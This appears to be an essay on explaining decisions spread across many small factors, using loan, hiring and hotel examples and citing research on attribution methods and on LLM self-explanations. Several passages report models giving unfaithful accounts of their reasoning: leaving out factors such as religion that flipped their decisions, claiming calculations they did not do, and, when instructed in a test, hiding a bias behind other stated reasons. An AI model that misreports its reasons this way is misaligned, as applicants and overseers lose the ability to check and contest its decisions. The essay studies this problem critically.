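The effective number equals the count of factors when their weights are equal and is lower when they aren't. For the first loan file, the weights add up to 6.0 and their squares add up to 0.9, so the effective number is 6.0²/0.9 = 40. The hiring study varied about eleven attributes, but its effective number is only about 4, so the weight is fairly concentrated. Telling a recruiter about experience, reputation, skills and daily rate would cover about 87% of it.

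The effective number doesn't measure how close the decision was. If 21 factors favoured declining and 19 favoured approving, each with a weight of 0.15, the effective number would still be 40, but removing three of the 21 would reverse the advice. So the tester also needs the removal results.

Errors in the weights also distort the effective number, pulling it towards the middle of its range. If each estimated weight is typically off by 0.1, the effective number for the first loan file would be about 30 instead of 40. For a decision that really rests on one factor with a weight of 3.5, tested alongside 39 irrelevant ones, it would be about 3.5 instead of 1. Splitting one factor into several, for example by listing each month's income separately, also raises the number, so cases can only be compared meaningfully if their lists of factors are equally detailed.

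### Why there may be no short sufficient reason

If the decision is spread over many weak factors, there may be no small set of facts that would have been enough for the refusal on its own.

In a majority vote among an odd number of equally weighted yes/no factors, a set of factors guarantees the outcome only if it contains more than half of them, because it must win even when every other factor votes the other way. With 101 factors, that means at least 51.

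Perhaps a guarantee is too much to ask, and 95% assurance would do. Suppose k named factors vote to decline and each of the remaining n − k is a fair coin, adding 1 for declining or −1 for approving. The coins add up to 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √(n − k). The named factors contribute k, so the vote goes their way unless the coins fall more than k below their average. For large n, the total of the coins is close to a normal distribution, which stays above −1.645 standard deviations 95% of the time. The smallest sufficient k therefore solves

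k / √(n − k) = 1.645

This gives about 16 of 101 factors, or about 164 of 10,001. The share shrinks as n grows, but the number rises roughly with the square root of n. Naming three of 101 factors raises the probability of the outcome only from 50% to 62%.

Researchers who work on formal explanations have studied both versions. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) defines a *sufficient reason* as a set of facts about the case that guarantees the decision and from which nothing can be dropped. Logicians call such a set a prime implicant. A decision can have many sufficient reasons. In the first loan refusal, any 21 of the 30 supporting factors are enough, because they outnumber the other 19 factors even if all of those favored approval. There are 14,307,150 ways to choose 21 factors from 30, and none of these sets is a better candidate for *the* reason than the others.

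*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) adds *necessary reasons*, which can't be violated without changing either the decision or the reason for it. In its example, a university rejects an applicant for two sufficient reasons. One is a failed essay and a failed interview, and the other is a low test score, a medium grade average and the same failed interview. The interview appears in both, so it is a necessary reason by itself and a natural one to give the applicant. In the first loan file, no factor appears in every sufficient reason. The smallest necessary reasons are sets of ten supporting factors, because reversing ten would leave twenty factors on each side.

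The 95% version can make a reason much shorter, but only when a few factors carry much of the weight, not when all the weights are equal. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an example with 1,000 yes/no factors, one of weight 1,000 and the others of weight 1, and a threshold of 1,250. Guaranteeing the outcome takes 251 factors, but the heavy factor alone gives the same outcome with a probability above 99.9999% if the others are fair coin flips.

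Better search methods won't help either, because a spread decision has no small set of factors to find. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, proved that deciding whether a small set of this kind exists is, as far as anyone knows, infeasible for models in general. For weighted sums, however, Subercaseaux and colleagues show that one can get very close efficiently by taking the factors in order of weight. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, have a fast method for models of any form, but it is sure to give short reasons only if the model's decisions have short guarantees on average, which a majority vote's don't.

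Treating the unnamed factors as fair coins is a strong assumption. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) allows them to follow any distribution, and the choice of distribution can affect the result more than the named factors do. If each of the 101 factors had a 60% chance of favouring refusal, the bank would refuse about 98% of applicants, so an explanation that named no factors would pass the 95% test. A bank that tells an applicant "95% of people with these three features are refused" should therefore also say what percentage of all applicants it refuses.

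### Where the estimates go wrong

**Interactions.** Late payments might count against an applicant only when debts are also high. A regression with one weight per factor would split this joint effect between the two factors and miss the condition. *SPEX* (2025) makes the same criticism of methods that score factors separately. Forty factors form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, too many to test one by one, but apparently few of them matter. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that the strongest 3–5% of interactions could reproduce a model's output with very little error. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), strong interactions in large groups usually come with strong effects in smaller groups inside them, so a tester can start with the smaller groups.

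A simple check is to use the estimated weights to predict the results of new random removals, and then run those removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues judge their method partly this way. Bad predictions mean the weights are missing something, possibly interactions between factors.

**Factors that go together.** Random variation breaks the link between, say, income and rent, so it creates some unrealistic applicants, whom the model may treat oddly. Methods that keep the link can give rent credit even if the model looks only at income. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces this problem to what it means for a factor to be absent. A method can replace the missing rent with a value drawn without regard to the rest of the file, or with one drawn from people with similar incomes. The two give the same answer only if the factors are independent.

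**Factors nobody listed.** *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how language models value features of hotel rooms from their choices between two options. Every model also preferred either option A or option B regardless of what the rooms were like. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026), a similar audit, found that a hotel's position in the list also mattered. An unlisted factor that varies from file to file leaves variation that the weights can't explain. If the factor is the same in every file, like the wording of the bank's instructions, it becomes part of the constant b and nobody will notice it.

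**Why methods give different results.** Many tools for assigning credit use *Shapley values*, an idea from game theory. A factor's Shapley value is its average effect when factors are added to an empty file one at a time, taken over every possible order. For the bankruptcy that appears twice, whichever mention is added first gets the full 3.5 and the other gets 0, so each averages 1.75. Removing either mention alone gives 0, and removing both gives 3.5. All three results are correct, but they measure different things.

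Such disagreements are common. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had encountered the problem in their daily work. Sarpong and Commey report that the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the factors in the same order. They also cite a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Language models add a further problem, because their output can vary from run to run. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) show in *llmSHAP* that some of the guarantees that make Shapley values attractive can fail when this happens.

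In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) trained a credit-scoring model on public data about 32,581 loan applications. They explained its predictions with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour near one case. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but agreed so weakly on the order of those features that the agreement could have been chance.

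They also worry that income raised the estimated risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the rest. Some split like this is to be expected, since a low income should raise the risk and a high one should lower it.

When a decision is spread across many factors, we should expect different methods to rank the factors differently. If forty weights are nearly equal, tiny differences between methods will reshuffle the ranking. The finding that the decision is spread can still hold, but a list of the "top three reasons" is unreliable because another method would have produced a different three.

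### Who can run the experiments

Developers and auditors can do all of this if they can query the model freely, but an applicant usually can't query the bank's model at all. The work doesn't have to cost much. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) spend about $1–2 on a typical investigation of 5 to 15 edits, though measuring forty small weights takes many more edits.

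A model asked for its reasons in a conversation has normally made the decision only once and has to rely on the information it has about itself. That information can be poor, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it does addition. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' own explanations of which details mattered were unstable and only weakly faithful. Explanations based on experiments were much more reliable but took far more computation. Their compromise uses the model's own explanation to choose which experiments to try first, which gave similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation. It may work less well for decisions spread over many factors, because the model's explanation is likely to leave most of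 them out.

An AI agent that can start new copies of itself can run the experiments on its own decision. The copies need the same instructions and an edited file, but they shouldn't see the original answer, because they may defend it.

Even ten runs can be informative if each one removes a random half of the facts. The first loan refusal would reverse in only about one run in 3,000. The second would reverse whenever the bankruptcy was missing, which would be about half the runs. If the bankruptcy appeared in two places and the agent removed the mentions separately, the second refusal would still reverse in about a quarter of the runs.

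## How explanations go wrong

A model that explains its decision without running such experiments can mislead by blaming one factor when many contributed, or by citing many when one was decisive. It might tell the first loan applicant that a short employment history was the problem, or tell the second that it weighed many factors when the bankruptcy alone settled the matter. A tester can catch both errors by removing factors. If the model still declines the first applicant without the employment history, that factor alone doesn't explain the decision. If it approves the second applicant once the unmentioned bankruptcy is removed, the explanation hid the deciding factor.

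### A simple story about hotels

In June 2026, Baig and colleagues compared the reasons models give for recommending a hotel with the attributes that affect their choices. They tested twelve models, ranging from small open ones with three billion parameters to Claude Fable 5. Each model made 3,024 choices among five invented hotels for a business traveller, a family on a budget or a couple who care about sustainability. The researchers randomized each hotel's attributes and its place in the list so they could measure the effect of each separately. The model named a hotel and then gave its reason in one or two sentences.

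| Change to a hotel | Effect on its chance of being recommended (percentage points) | Share of total importance |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 | 35.7% |
| Price of $249 instead of $129 | −30.0 | 33.8% |
| Eco-certificate | +11.6 | 13.1% |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 | 9.4% |
| Last in the list instead of first | −3.7 | 4.1% |
| Part of a chain instead of independent | −1.8 | 2.0% |
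| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 | 1.7% |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 | 0.1% |

Each attribute's share is its largest effect divided by the sum of the largest effects of all eight attributes. Rating and price together account for about 70% of the total, and the effective number of factors is about 3.7, so these recommendations are only partly spread across many factors. An explanation that named only the rating and the price would usually be a fair summary.

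The researchers measured stated importance by counting how often each attribute came up in 35,223 reasons. They ranked the attributes once by mentions and once by measured importance. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.59 to 0.85 across the models, with a median of about 0.69.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model can beat the median by giving the same stock explanation for every choice. With eight attributes, a model that always wrote "good rating, good price" would score about 0.76, provided those two attributes really did have the most weight.

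The models rarely mentioned the number of reviews, although it carried 9.4% of the importance. List position had a small average effect, but Gemini 2.0 Flash was about 26 percentage points more likely to recommend a hotel when it was listed first, which is close to the average effect of a top rating. List position came up in at most 0.7% of reasons, so a traveller reading that model's reasons would almost never learn this.

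The models also named an attribute that they barely used. One model mentioned the hotel's brand in 55% of its reasons, while brand made up only 2.0% of the importance on average across all twelve models, so the gap for that model may be smaller. The average also hides differences between travellers. Belonging to a chain counted against a hotel most when the models advised the sustainability-minded couple, and made no detectable difference for the business traveller.

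The limit of one or two sentences can explain why the models left attributes out, but not why they used some of that space to mention brand. Asking for the reason before the choice shifted no attribute's effect by more than 0.8 points, so the models apparently did not start to rely on the reasons they had just written.

The hotels were synthetic and lacked the photographs and written reviews that real listings have. Two of the three researchers work for a travel company, which provided the computing resources.

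### A neat account of messy arithmetic

Models also oversimplify when they explain what happens inside their networks. Nikankin and colleagues found that the neurons doing arithmetic each follow a crude rule. When they switched off all the neurons that followed one type of rule, accuracy on the sums that the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. It did not fall further partly because the remaining rules still contributed to the right answer. Another model, Pythia-6.9B, got almost nothing right when they switched off 25 of the relevant neurons in each of its later layers.

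On average, more rules applied to the sums that Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, but the rules' combined support for the correct number was slightly weaker. The outcome of the loan file likewise depends on the combined strength of the factors rather than how many there are.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 is an excellent justification of its answer, because the schoolbook method does show that the sum is 95. But it is not an accurate account of how the model got there.

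Anthropic found a worse case when it asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which the model can't easily work out. Claude sometimes said it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one inside the network. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the computation they found in the network, including an intermediate step for the square root of 64. The model can evidently describe its work correctly when it follows the steps a person would write down.

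If an AI wrongly explains how it added two numbers, the error does little harm, because anyone can check the sum. An applicant who is refused a loan has to rely much more on the explanation, because there is no similar way to check the decision.

### "Many factors" as cover for one

Suppose the model tells the applicant with a bankruptcy on record, "I weighed many factors, and on balance they pointed to refusal." This is literally true, but it hides the fact that the bankruptcy was decisive. If the record is wrong, the applicant won't learn that correcting it would reverse the decision.

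There seems to be no experiment showing that models use this phrase to hide a decisive factor, but there is good evidence that they leave out factors that changed their decision. The hint experiments plant a clue, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues looked for influences of a kind found in ordinary applications. They compared pairs of files that differed in one factor and picked out the pairs in which the decision flipped. A second language model then checked whether the reasoning for either version gave that factor as a reason. They called a factor unmentioned if it was given as a reason in at most 30% of the flipped pairs. Dismissing a factor as irrelevant counted as mentioning it, but merely repeating it from the file did not.

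Religion affected Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions, but the model cited it in only 12.4% of the cases where it flipped the decision. In one pair, the two files differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one application, treating the ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation looks sensible when read alone, so the omission is visible only when the two are compared.

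The researchers found unmentioned effects of gender in five of the seven models in hiring, five in loans and three in university admissions. They also found unmentioned effects of race or ethnicity in all three tasks. Every gender effect favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Training a model to reason at length did not seem to help. On loans, QwQ-32B had as many unmentioned factors as a related model without that training.

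Grok 4.1 Fast disclosed much more than the other models. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant to the finances. The study's rules count that as a mention, but a reader would take it to mean that the background had no effect. The researchers believe Grok still has such biases in admissions decisions, but these weren't listed as unmentioned factors because Grok often mentioned them.

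The closest thing to a deliberate cover-up comes from a test of the method. The researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour applicants because of a particular factor and not to mention this in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases, so in at least those cases the model based its decisions on a hidden factor and wrote down other reasons. Because the model was following instructions, this doesn't show that models do the same on their own initiative.

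It is harder to tell how decisive the unmentioned factors were. Suppose applicants' log-odds are normally distributed around the approval threshold, with a standard deviation of 2. Adding 0.15, the weight of one factor in the first loan file, to everyone's log-odds would move about 3% of applicants across the threshold. A factor that settled 3% of cases outright and had no effect on the others would produce the same average effect. The reported effects are about this size, so they could come from either kind of factor.

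If religion has a small effect on every applicant's decision, the flipped cases were close calls that many factors produced together, though those applicants would still want to know that religion was one of them. To check whether the effect is small, a tester would have to take the flipped files and remove the other factors one at a time. If removing almost any of them also flips the decision, religion was one of many small influences.

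The rewritten files may have differed in more than the intended factor. The researchers discarded 42% of the candidate factors for this reason, but they may have missed some flawed ones. They also point out that an unmentioned factor isn't necessarily improper, since a model may use a legitimate criterion without writing it down.

### Reasons learned from people

Anthropic guessed that models learn to explain their arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written. The same guess would account for both kinds of mismatch in the hotel audit. People often recommend a hotel because they trust the brand, but hardly anyone writes that they chose one because it was at the top of the list. A model that based its explanations on such texts would mention brand too often and position almost never, regardless of what influenced its choice. This explanation fits the results well, but the audit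 did not test it.

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people, too, have little direct access to the causes of their judgments and explain them with theories about what would normally matter. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) concludes that such explanations are right when the theory is right and wrong when the real influence isn't obvious. For example, someone who chose a hotel because of its place in a list might credit its guest rating, which is a more obvious influence.

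The wording of a question can also lead a model to oversimplify. Someone who asks "What was the main reason?" assumes there was one. The model could answer that there wasn't, but picking a plausible candidate is easier. Even the hotel audit used the singular "reason" in its question. There seems to be no direct test of how much this wording matters, though one would be easy to run. A tester could ask the same model about the same file twice, once for the main reason and once for how widely the decision was spread across factors, and compare both answers with the measured weights.

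Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the form of the question matters for people. They analysed data from 1,396 participants who rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and fluency in an AI model's answers, and then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models. The participants were never asked how important length, formatting or refusals were to them. Yet these features were linked to the scores at least as strongly as the researchers' text-based measures of the qualities participants were asked about.

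Participants could also comment in their own words, and some mentioned length. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their scores, and those who asked for longer ones gave it more. So people could say something accurate about a concrete feature when the format allowed it. This is only a correlation, because nobody varied the length of the answers at random.

### What audiences do with weak reasons

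Anyone who wants to be convincing has a motive to leave weak reasons out. Obermaier and Koch's *The paradox of argument strength* reports four experiments on the effect of adding weak arguments to a strong one. In one, a politician supported a new railway line because it would save passengers 30 minutes. Some readers also learned that the route would have fewer curves, less noise and less vibration. These readers supported the project less than those who had seen only the strong argument.

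The table gives average support on a scale from 1 to 5. The extra arguments for the cultural centre were meant to be weak, but readers rated them slightly above the middle of the scale, so the table lists them as moderate.

| Project | Strong argument alone | With weak arguments added | With moderate arguments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 | – |
| Swimming pool renovation | 4.32 | 4.04 | – |
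| Health check | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |
| Cultural centre renovation | 3.88 | – | 4.22 |

In Obermaier and Koch's interpretation, people add up arguments of reasonable strength but average them when some are clearly weak. For the first loan refusal, a listener who adds thirty pushes of 0.15 gets 4.5, while one who averages them gets 0.15, the same as for a single push.

Two of the experiments also had a group that saw only the three weaker arguments, and both times this group was the least convinced. An honest explanation of the first loan refusal contains only weak reasons. The researchers' advice to omit weak arguments is sensible for someone making a speech, but following it here would leave the model with no reasons to give.

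The experiments were small, with 36 to 62 people in each group, and none used close to thirty arguments. The weak arguments always came before the strong one, and most readers had little personal stake in the topic.

Longer lists of reasons can also make the writer seem biased. *15 reasons you should read this article!* describes three experiments that Catapano ran with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala on how many arguments to give. In one, people saw either three or nine arguments for a brand of iced coffee. In another, they read either one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant by the same person. Writers who gave more arguments seemed more knowledgeable but also more biased, and the two impressions largely cancelled out.

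Catapano also describes an earlier experiment in which students read three or nine arguments for a campus policy. Students with little at stake found nine more convincing than three, whatever their quality. Students with more at stake read more carefully and found nine weak arguments less convincing than three weak ones. A loan officer who has to answer for the decision presumably reads carefully too, and might trust the model less after seeing all thirty factors, even though the complete list is the more accurate explanation.

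These reactions could shape models through training, because developers use people's ratings of answers to decide which behaviour to reinforce. If raters prefer an explanation with one strong reason, models will learn to supply one. Research that Chen and colleagues cite suggests that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, which favours a confident main reason. But it also suggests that systems trained to imitate human ratings give longer answers higher ratings, which could favour a longer list. The persuasion experiments can't show which kind of explanation raters would favour, since they measured whether readers agreed with a proposal, not whether they understood how someone had reached a decision.

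### How well people know their own weights

A bank that replaced the model with a human loan officer would not necessarily get better explanations. Since at least the early 1970s, psychologists have tested how well people can explain their own judgments. They ask people to judge many cases, use those judgments to estimate how much weight each piece of information received, and compare the estimates with the weights people report. The two match only partly, with correlations typically between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools.

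Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that people can report how they weighed many factors with moderate to high accuracy. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch, with nine attributes for each option. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 in the one with films.

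A panel of 147 decision researchers and others in the field had predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. Morris and colleagues argue that many earlier studies underestimated people by assuming that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Only 40% of their participants did so, while the others used shortcuts.

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report accurately. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. For films, the correlation was 0.52 without the few people who had used one attribute. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% identified their method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

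To test whether people were just inferring their weights from their own choices, Morris and colleagues paid other participants to infer the weights from those same choices. These observers did worse, with average correlations lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the people who made the choices seem to have known something about them that an observer could not see.

The hotel audit's range of 0.59 to 0.85 is similar to these human results, but it measures something different. People rated every attribute on a scale after the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they chose. The models wrote a sentence or two, and the audit counted which attributes they mentioned. The audit also had no outside observers for comparison. Someone who knew what hotel guests usually care about, but had never seen a model's choices, might have ranked the attributes just as well.

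Neither test would work on the first loan file, where all forty factors weigh the same. A correlation measures whether someone reports higher weights for the factors that actually weigh more. If a person or a model correctly reported forty equal weights, the correlation would be undefined.

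## Choosing what to say

A model that has measured its weights has far more information than fits in an answer. For the first loan refusal, it has forty weights of 0.15, and the reader may read only fifty words. It should choose which details to keep based on what the reader wants to do with the answer. The sample explanations below are all for that first applicant, and each is under 60 words.

### Saying that no single fact decided

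> I recommend declining the application. Of the forty facts I weighed, thirty counted against it and ten counted for it, all about equally, so correcting any one of them would not change my advice.

A loan officer who reads this answer will rightly conclude that checking one entry can't settle the matter. The applicant will learn that a longer employment history won't be enough on its own. But the answer names none of the forty facts, so neither of them can tell whether the file contains a mistake or see that the model used the applicant's postcode. Some people will also wrongly assume that, because every reason was small, the decision was close.

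The last sentence makes the explanation testable. In the bankruptcy case that sentence would be false, and anyone who can query the model could find that out.

### Grouping the facts into themes

Suppose twelve of the thirty facts against the applicant concern income and employment, nine concern debts, six concern payment history, and three concern other matters, including the postcode.

> I recommend declining the application. Income and employment made up 40% of the case against it, debts 30%, payment history 20% and other details 10%. Each group combines several small facts. Ten facts counted in the applicant's favour, and together they had a third as much weight as the case against.

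This tells the applicant roughly where the problems are, and it lets the officer judge whether a careful lender would look at the same things. But the applicant might wrongly conclude that fixing the largest group, income and employment, would be enough. Removing all twelve facts in that group lowers the probability that declining is right only to 76.9%, so the model would still decline. The explanation also hides the postcode under "other details".

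The result depends on how the bank groups the facts. If it merges income, employment and debts into one group called "ability to repay", that group contains 21 facts and makes up 70% of the case. Removing 21 facts reverses the advice, so the same refusal now seems to rest on a single theme. Neither grouping is wrong, but a bank that chooses one after seeing the decision can make a decision based on many factors look as if it rests on one. It should fix the groups in advance and use them for every applicant.

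### Naming the largest factors and what they leave out

> I recommend declining the application. A short employment history, high card balances and a recent missed payment all counted against it. Together they make up only 10% of the weight against it, and 27 other facts each counted as much as any one of these.

The applicant now has three facts to check and knows that they are only examples. The second sentence prevents the false impressions that a list of three reasons would give on its own. The main risk is that people will remember the three facts and forget the percentage.

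This form works better when the weights are uneven. In the hiring study, four attributes covered about 87% of the weight, so an explanation that named them would leave out little. In the loan file all the weights are equal, so someone has to choose the three examples on other grounds. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that this choice gives the decision maker a great deal of power it may use for its own ends. For example, a bank that sells savings accounts could always pick low savings as one of the three. It is better to choose examples that are useful to the applicant, such as the facts that most often contain errors.

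### Saying how much would have to change

> I recommend declining the application. With everything else the same, I would recommend approval only if eleven of the thirty facts against it were in its favour instead.

Reversing ten facts makes approval and denial equally likely, and reversing an eleventh makes approval more likely. The first applicant will rightly conclude that they are far from approval. For the second applicant, the same form of explanation is shorter and much more useful: "Without the bankruptcy, I would recommend approval."

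Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes the ideal one as changing as little as possible, but recommends giving several different ones in many situations. In the first loan file, changing any eleven of the thirty facts would change the decision, so there are 54,627,300 equally small sets of changes to choose from.

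*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual explanation. The first identifies a part of the file where any change would reverse the decision. Such explanations are concise but may not exist. The second gives new values that would reverse the decision. Explanations of this kind always exist, but there can be very many of them. In one example, a program chooses the cinema for a friend because the day is freezing and the friend likes reading. This choice has no explanation of the first kind, because no part of the description would guarantee a different outing if it changed. A friend who preferred climbing, for instance, would also go to the cinema on a freezing day.

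Someone still has to turn a list of changed facts into things a person can do. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant who needs a higher income. Moving to a better-paid job would raise income but reset the length of employment, which also counts, while waiting for a raise would improve both. To recommend the right route, the bank would have to know a lot about the applicant's life, and Barocas and colleagues point out that collecting this information intrudes on the autonomy the explanation was supposed to protect.

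Models are also bad at estimating what change would reverse a decision without running experiments. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, make simple predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000. They then asked each model what change would have reversed its own prediction. They could check the answers because they had collected the model's prediction for every possible combination of facts.

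When asked for a change to the facts that would alter their prediction, the models usually named one that worked but was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 described the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time when asked what would have made it predict a price above $1.5 million for a house. When asked for the smallest change, the models tended to name one too small to work. On the income task, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. These tasks involved only two to four facts, and there is little reason to expect better answers when a decision rests on forty.

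### Pointing to the track record

> I recommend declining. In a past trial, the bank lent to 200 applicants whose files I score about the same as this one, and 190 failed to repay.

This gives no reasons, but it may be what a loan officer most needs when deciding whether to follow the advice. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, note that information about a system's reliability can help doctors justify accepting or overriding its advice. Reasons can be a poor guide to reliability. In one experiment they cite, explanations with no information in them produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones.

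A model that relies partly on postcodes can have an excellent record, but the officer might take a good record as proof that the model uses proper reasons. The applicant also gets nothing to check or correct.

Good records of refusals are also hard to find, which is why the sample text refers to a trial. A bank normally never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem with bail in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court if released. They estimated the missing outcomes from similar defendants, which works only if the judges weren't acting on important information that wasn't in the records.

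### A short answer with the full list on request

A model can give any of these short answers and offer to list all forty facts, showing which way each one counted and how much. The list lets the applicant find errors and lets an auditor see that the postcode was used. Most people probably won't ask for it, so the short answer has to give the right impression by itself. "Because of A, B and C, and I can tell you more if you like" is nearly as misleading as "Because of A, B and C" alone.

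Companies may resist giving detailed explanations. Barocas and colleagues argue that giving people more and more explanations, or letting them explore the effects of specific changes, eventually reveals the whole model. When a model only adds up weights, a single complete list already reveals most of it. Revealing the model would make it easy to copy and would help applicants raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

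### Deciding by a simpler rule

The options so far keep the model as it is and look for words to describe it. The alternative is to change how the bank decides:

> The bank declines anyone with at least three of these five factors: a past bankruptcy, a missed payment this year, debts above half of income, under a year in the job, and no savings. This applicant missed a payment this year, has debts above half of their income, and has been in their job for under a year.

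Everything a listener is likely to infer about the decision from this explanation is true. All three marks mattered, nothing else did, and removing any one of them would lead to approval. The listener could still be wrong to assume that the five marks are the best guide to who will repay.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for this option. Rudin argues that an explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

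An explanation can match the model's predictions while giving the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts whether people will be arrested again, using their age and criminal record but not their race. Because race correlates with both, a rule based on race could reproduce many of the predictions, and someone might wrongly conclude that the model uses race.

Rudin also calls it a myth that simple models are necessarily less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table. For example, US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors, but three rules based on age and the number of past crimes are just as accurate.

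Jung and colleagues found something similar in 165,000 bail cases. A score based only on a defendant's age and number of missed court dates performed almost identically to a complex model that used 64 facts. Jung and colleagues estimated that if courts followed the score, they could set bail for half as many defendants, and the share who failed to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%.

They built such rules by selecting a few facts, fitting weights to them, and rounding the weights to small whole numbers. On 22 other datasets, they measured the AUC, which is how often a rule gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Rules with at most five facts averaged 87%, while complex models that used all the available facts (38 on average) averaged 92%.

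To explain why the loss is so small, they treat a short rule's score as the full model's score plus random noise. If A is the full model's AUC, and γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the scores among cases of the same kind, then

AUC of the short rule = Φ( Φ⁻¹(A) / √(1 + γ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Noise with half the variance of the scores would lower an AUC of 92% to 87%, the same loss as in their results.

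Short rules do much worse when many independent facts carry equal weight. If each of forty such facts is equally likely to point either way, the majority among five of them agrees with the majority among all forty only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even twenty of the forty agree with the whole only about 74% of the time. The short rules in these studies presumably did well because a few facts carried most of the information or were correlated with the others. A short rule therefore loses the most accuracy when a decision is spread across many factors, which is also what makes the decision hard to explain.

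A rule that uses many facts can also be simple. "Count the forty facts and decline if more than half are against the applicant" is one sentence and gives the same advice as the model in the loan example. Models that only add up the effects of separate facts seem to lose little accuracy. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models on 13 datasets. Complex models reached an average AUC of 0.917, additive models 0.900, and plain weighted sums 0.883. They attribute the gap between complex and additive models to interactions between facts.

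One reply to Rudin is that an accurate simple model may exist but take time, effort and possibly expert knowledge to find (*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, 2024). *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) answers that many different models often predict about equally well on the same data. It argues that because researchers can now search this set for simple models, there is often no excuse for using an opaque one.

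Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations that only approximate what a model does. They cite a study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions using a model's advice, with the parts of each X-ray that influenced the model highlighted. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than the model alone. They were more likely to follow the advice when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Another study found that approximate explanations helped people predict how a model would respond to changed inputs. These studies show that approximate explanations can be useful, but a wrong explanation still doesn't help the applicant who receives it.

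Rudin's case is also weaker for the letters and free text that people often give to language models, because someone first has to extract the facts from the text. A language model could do that and leave the decision to a published rule. The applicant could then check both the extracted facts and the arithmetic.

A drawback of simple rules is that each error matters more. One wrong entry hardly affects a decision that rests on forty equal facts, but under the five-mark rule it could easily lose someone a loan. However, the applicant can easily see which entries to check under the five-mark rule, and there are fewer to get wrong. Rudin points out that if people make mistakes in 1% of entries, most forms with more than 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

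The rule the bank states has to be the one that makes the decision. If a model weighs forty facts and then writes a simple rule that gives the same answer, that rule justifies the decision but doesn't explain how the model reached it.

### Matching the explanation to its purpose

| What the listener wants | Most useful explanation | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| To contest the decision | The full list of facts | Where each fact came from |
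| To learn what to change | The size of change needed | Several realistic ways to achieve it |
| To decide whether to trust the advice | The track record | The main themes and their shares |
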